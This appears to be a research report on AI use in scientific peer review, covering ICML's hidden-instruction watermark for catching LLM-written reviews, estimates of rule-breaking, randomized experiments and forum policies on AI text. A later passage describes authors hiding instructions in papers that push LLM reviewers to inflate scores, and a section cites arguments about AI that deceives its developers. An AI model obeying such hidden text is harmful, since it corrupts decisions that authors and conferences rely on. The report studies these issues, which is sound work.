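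To enforce the ban, ICML used a hidden-instruction watermark, which is machine-readable text in a PDF that instructs an LLM to include chosen phrases in its output. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of about 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to an LLM and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain the phrases. Software searched the reviews for them, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

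Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They wanted an error rate that does not depend on how people write. If organisers looked for a fixed phrase that LLMs favour, a reviewer who naturally used it would be accused every time. When the phrases are chosen at random, a reviewer's habits can match them only by luck.

A reviewer working without an LLM is very unlikely to use both of the paper's phrases by chance. If the reviewer happens to use ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that both are among them is 10/170,000 × 9/169,999, or about 1 in 320 million. Over 53,000 such reviews, roughly the number written under the ban, the chance of even one false match is less than 2 in 10,000. ICML puts this chance at about 1 in 10,000. By comparison, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human reviews would make about five mistakes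 over the same number of reviews, and would almost certainly make at least one.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the watermark identified 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers tied to them. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. All the flagged reviewers had agreed to work without LLMs, and ICML had not imposed the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rule. The penalty was still broad, because the reciprocal reviewers' co-authors also lost a paper.

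A watermark match is strong evidence that someone put the PDF through an LLM, but not that the review is bad, and the chairs said they were not judging quality. The watermark therefore suits a total ban better than a rule that allows some LLM help. It also flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive rule, which let reviewers upload the paper, and ICML took no action on those.

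The absence of a match is weak evidence that a reviewer did not use an LLM. The watermark was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so reviewers could remove it or delete the phrases. It also misses anyone who asks an LLM about a paper and then writes the review by hand. Some LLMs ignore the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. If LLMs complied 80% of the time, only about 200 reviews would have escaped for this reason, compared with the 795 that were flagged.

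### How many ICML reviewers broke the ban?

Kim and colleagues compared the watermark results with an anonymous survey and with Pangram's classification of a sample of reviews.

| Measure under the no-LLM rule | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.5% flagged | About 53,000 reviews |
| Survey | 22.5% admitted using an LLM | 732 reviewers |
| Pangram | 52.2% classed as human-written | A sample of reviews of papers under the rule |

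The watermark figure is a minimum because it mostly catches careless copying. The survey picks up hidden uses, such as asking an LLM to explain a proof, but depends on reviewers answering honestly. It also counts reviewers rather than reviews, so someone who used an LLM for one of several reviews counts in full. If reviewers wrote similar numbers of reviews, no more than 22.5% of reviews should be affected.

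ICML did not invite the 506 reviewers it had caught to take part in the survey. Including them would raise the share only to roughly 26%, because about 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. Non-response could matter more, since only 1,311 of nearly 18,000 reviewers took part, and those who had broken the rule had a reason to stay away. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented among respondents, but correcting for this changed the result only to 23.3%.

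Pangram's figure implies that 47.8% of the reviews were AI-generated or mixed, about twice what the survey suggests. The sampling error is about six percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap. Some of these reviews may have followed the rules, because the ban exempted grammar checkers, some of which now use LLMs. People's own writing may also have become more like that of LLMs since the human reviews Saha and colleagues used were written.

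But Pangram can also undercount LLM use. In Saha and colleagues' tests, it classed 74.7% of LLM-polished reviews as human-written, and it cannot detect when a reviewer used an LLM only for help with reading. Under ICML's permissive rule, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers reported using an LLM, yet Pangram classed more than a third of reviews in a sample from that group as human-written.

ICML randomly assigned reviewers who accepted either rule to the ban or the permissive rule. The detector Pangram classed 48.2% of their reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. Because the assignment was random, the gap of about 13 points is good evidence that Pangram was detecting real LLM use and that the ban reduced it. The gap doesn't show that every review labelled as AI or mixed broke the ban. The true share of violations is probably far above 1.5%, and the survey and Pangram's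 results are compatible with anything from a fifth to a half of reviews.

Some reviewers broke the permissive rule too. Of 425 surveyed reviewers working under it, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, most often asking an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions. Many who admitted questionable uses blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. Some respondents suggested that conferences provide an approved LLM that logs what reviewers ask it. This would record LLM use directly, but only for reviewers who used that LLM instead of their own.

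## What AI writing changes in reviews, decisions and whole research fields

Counting AI-written reviews doesn't show whether they lead to worse decisions. In 2026, ICML studied part of this question by randomly choosing which papers and reviewers its LLM ban covered.

### The ICML experiment

Kim and colleagues started with the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the permissive rule, which let reviewers use an LLM for limited help. They moved a random 10% of these papers to the no-LLM rule. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the two groups should come from the rules.

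| Outcome | No-LLM rule (1,686 papers) | Permissive rule (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Area chairs' rating of reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The gap in acceptance could easily be chance. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out a large effect on decisions but not a gap of one or two points. It also understates the contrast between the rules, because some reviewers of papers under the permissive rule could have been working under the ban.

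To get a cleaner contrast, Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among reviewers who accepted either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, they randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. Reviewers from both groups reviewed 940 papers. Within these papers, average scores differed by 0.002 points and confidence by 0.004. Reviews under the permissive rule were 199 characters (about 5.5%) longer, compared with 7% in the first comparison.

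Area chairs rated the reviews about equally in the paired comparison, but slightly preferred those written under the permissive rule in the larger one. The extra length of those reviews may explain some of the preference. Half of it disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, and an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022 had found that people rate reviews higher when they are padded with useless text.

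These results don't show that fully AI-written reviews are harmless. Both rules forbade such reviews, so the experiment didn't compare them with human ones. Many reviewers also broke the rules, and the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written was only 13 percentage points higher under the ban. If an LLM-written review scored a paper half a point higher than a human one would, that difference in use would raise the average score by about 0.065 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

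The evidence about light use is stronger because the rules affected it much more. In the survey, reviewers under the permissive rule were about four times as likely to report using an LLM as those under the ban. If asking an LLM to explain a proof or tidy a paragraph often changed reviewers' scores, the average scores would probably have differed between the two groups.

An area chair rating the quality of a review can see that it is detailed and well organised, but may not notice that one of its criticisms is false. Reviewers' own impressions are no more reliable. Of those who used an LLM, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, but the area chairs saw little or no difference between the groups.

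### AI feedback on human reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested AI feedback on peer reviews at ICLR 2025. Reviewers wrote their own reviews, and an LLM system then suggested improvements to about half of them, chosen at random. An hour after a reviewer submitted, two LLMs separately looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Other LLMs merged the suggestions, removed wrong or petty ones and ran final quality tests. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

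Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the reviews in the control group, so about a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 pairs, but Thakkar and colleagues had picked these pairs from reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer was in the feedback group, perhaps because clearer criticisms are easier to answer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, but the difference is not statistically significant.

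Some reviewers reconsidered their comments when revising them. One had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. But another reviewer pasted in two questions that the system had offered as examples, which ICML's permissive rule would have forbidden. The trial is still the best evidence that AI can improve reviews, and it worked with a 2024 model at about 50 cents per review. Reviewers had already read the paper and formed an opinion before seeing any AI text, so the trial provides little evidence about reviewers who start with the LLM.

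### When AI-assisted reviews meet AI-assisted papers

If authors and reviewers both use LLMs, the reviews might favour papers written in the same style. Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It seemed large in the raw scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025. On a ten-point scale, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points in favour of AI-assisted papers.

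The extra leniency of AI-assisted reviews towards AI-assisted papers mostly disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had both AI-assisted and human reviews, it fell to about 0.1 points, just short of statistical significance. They then sorted the papers by quality, using one human review of each paper set aside for this purpose, and found no significant difference in leniency between AI-assisted and other papers at any quality level. They conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general. AI-assisted papers benefit more on average because more of them are weak. They made up 6.2% of the lowest quality group and 2.2% of the highest.

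This is probably right, but the test within quality levels was not very sensitive because the two middle groups contained only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers. A regression across different papers still found about half a point of extra leniency in those groups. There may therefore be a modest bias towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality, the ones for which a single review can decide the outcome.

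The general leniency towards weak papers is better established, and it is much greater when an LLM reviews without a person. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers on its own, it gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality, so an area chair would learn almost nothing from its scores. Reviewers who used LLMs still separated good papers from bad ones, though less sharply than reviewers who didn't.

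GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are not all lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 LLMs with human reviewers on 898 papers. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points above the human average, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below it. If reviewers let LLMs judge papers for them, a paper's score could depend on which LLM each reviewer uses.

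Area chairs, who sum up the reviews and recommend a decision, also use LLMs. About 49% of their meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 showed signs of LLM text. Papers with such meta-reviews were accepted slightly more often than others with similar scores, by about five percentage points for a paper with an even chance of acceptance. But the area chairs don't seem to have copied an LLM's recommendations. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 230 papers, it recommended accepting 19.1% of them, while the conference had accepted 46.5%.

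The content of reviews has also changed. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by topic. After LLMs appeared, reviews became longer and more fluent, with more summary and less discussion of originality and replicability. These differences were clearer when the team compared reviews with signs of LLM help to reviews without them. In contrast, most of the LLMs that Li and colleagues tested raised replication more often than people did, but their prompt named reproducibility as something to assess, and a hurried reviewer's prompt may not. The shift is a loss if it continues, because a summary is easy to generate and tells authors nothing new, whereas judging originality requires knowledge of the field.

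AI reviewers also give authors a new way to cheat. An author can hide text in a paper that people don't see but that an LLM may follow as an instruction. ICML used the same weakness in its watermark to catch reviewers. Li and colleagues found that hidden text could lift weak papers to acceptance-level scores in a substantial fraction of cases, although some models were much less susceptible than others. ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct. Reviewers who read the paper and judge it themselves are much harder to manipulate this way.

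### Fluent prose as a sign of careful work

Most readers of a paper never see its reviews, and a preprint may have none. Readers judge a paper partly by how it is written, and an LLM can now produce polished, complicated English in seconds.

This would explain why prose no longer indicates quality, but Kusumegi and colleagues found a stronger effect in LLM-assisted preprints, where complex writing had become a sign of lower quality. This reversal remained after they accounted for research field and month of posting, and it also appeared when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

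One possible reason for the reversal is that their detector tends to miss authors who heavily edit LLM output. The papers it flags would then include a disproportionate share of unedited text, and the most elaborate prose might come from authors who edited least. In that case, the finding would apply mainly to unedited output and less to AI-assisted writing in general. The measure of quality is also rough. Kusumegi and colleagues counted a preprint from 2023 or later as successful if it had been published by June 2024, which is too early for many good papers in slow fields. But reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024, which don't depend on publication delays, showed the same pattern.

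Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if editors can't rely on the prose to judge a paper, they may rely more on the author's name and institution. Researchers whose first language isn't English seem to have gained the most from LLMs, and many of them would then lose part of that gain.

The effects on what researchers read look better. Authors who adopted LLMs became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less cited on average. Adopters may differ from other authors, so Kusumegi and colleagues also studied the launch of Microsoft's AI search tool, Bing Chat, in February 2023. After the launch, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, relative to people who came through Google. A *Nature* study described in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*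 found that AI tools help individual scientists but narrow the attention of science as a whole. Both findings can be true, since each researcher could read more widely while the field concentrates on fewer topics.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Readers need indirect signs of quality only when they can't check the work itself. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No reviewer could have read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib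 communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and steps already proved, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that statement is a tiny part of the 17 million lines. They also have to decide which theorems are worth having. An LLM could generate thousands of correct but pointless ones, so slop can still pass computer checking.

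Researchers in most other fields can't check claims this way. In machine learning, they can rerun an experiment if the authors share their code, but they still have to judge whether it measures what the authors say it does. For an argument about how future AI systems will behave, there may be no experiment to rerun.

### AI-written work in alignment research

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, includes some mathematics and many experiments, but an important part is argument about systems that don't exist yet. Much of this research appears as preprints, position papers and forum posts, often without peer review. arXiv's rule on position papers in computer science probably sends more of the argumentative work to forums.

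Errors in this kind of work can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a post argues that a training method would keep a far more capable AI honest. An LLM can make that argument read well even if it is unsound. Nobody can test the method on such a system today, so a mistake might be discovered only after a developer had relied on it.

The hope that AI will speed up alignment research depends on people being able to catch such mistakes. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, Schulman and Wu described a plan for AI systems at OpenAI to do more and more of the research while people reviewed it. They argued that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI help. If so, easily produced AI-written work is mostly an opportunity, because experts can discard the bad ideas and keep the good ones.

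John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that slop is more likely to lead to disaster than an AI that deliberately deceives its developers. In his scenario, a company asks an early powerful AI how to align its successors and gets an answer that looks right but isn't. The company's researchers don't notice the errors and use the answer to build the next system.

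Neither argument rests on measurements of AI-written alignment work. The closest evidence comes from peer review in machine learning. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which someone inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. This is evidence against relying on unaided human review, and it gives some support to the idea that AI can help with checking.

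AI can also help authors find mistakes before anyone else reads the paper. In 2026, ICML gave authors feedback from a Gemini-based system before they submitted, and it reports that they used the feedback to fix gaps in theory and run new experiments. This is ICML's account of its own programme, and it doesn't show how many errors the system missed. But the programme is a good example of AI-assisted work that isn't slop, because authors used the AI to check their papers.

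### What the forums allow

LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment work appears, has already changed its approach to AI writing once. Its rules also apply to posts on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site the same team runs for alignment researchers, because those posts appear on LessWrong too.

LessWrong's original policy barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text and established users from posting LLM output with little or no editing. Anyone using AI writing help was supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. LessWrong later acknowledged that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

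Authors may now publish LLM-written text if they put it in a labelled block that names the model. Light editing doesn't require a block, but having an LLM rewrite several sentences in a row does. Authors can still use ideas and facts they found with an LLM's help in ordinary text if they write the words themselves. The moderators want readers to be able to treat ordinary text as the author's own testimony, so it should say that a result surprised the author only if it did.

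In the comments on the original policy, one user argued that even a wholly AI-generated post should be welcome if it passed every quality check. The reply on LessWrong was that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either, and that the LLM submissions the site receives are much weaker than that. This is a good reason to screen unknown authors strictly, but a weaker one to distrust an experienced researcher who uses an LLM and checks the result.

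The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site that also carries work on AI safety, has a similar problem. Its moderators describe posts that look worth reading but pad a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas with repetition. The forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed uses they didn't need to mention, and others claimed at the top of low-effort AI text that they had edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum began testing automatic labels based on a post's Pangram score (EA Forum, 2026). Its moderators had been using Pangram internally and found it "remarkably accurate", though this is their impression from moderating posts, not the result of a controlled test.

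Both forums label the wording of a post, which is easier to assess than its reasoning. A researcher who has an LLM write up weeks of careful experiments may get the same label as someone who posts the first thing an LLM produced, and readers may skip both. Someone who rewrites an LLM's flawed argument by hand gets no label. Flawed arguments are a greater danger to alignment research than LLM wording, so it would help if authors also stated which claims they had checked and how, with links to any code or data. Authors could lie about this too, but readers would have something specific to test.
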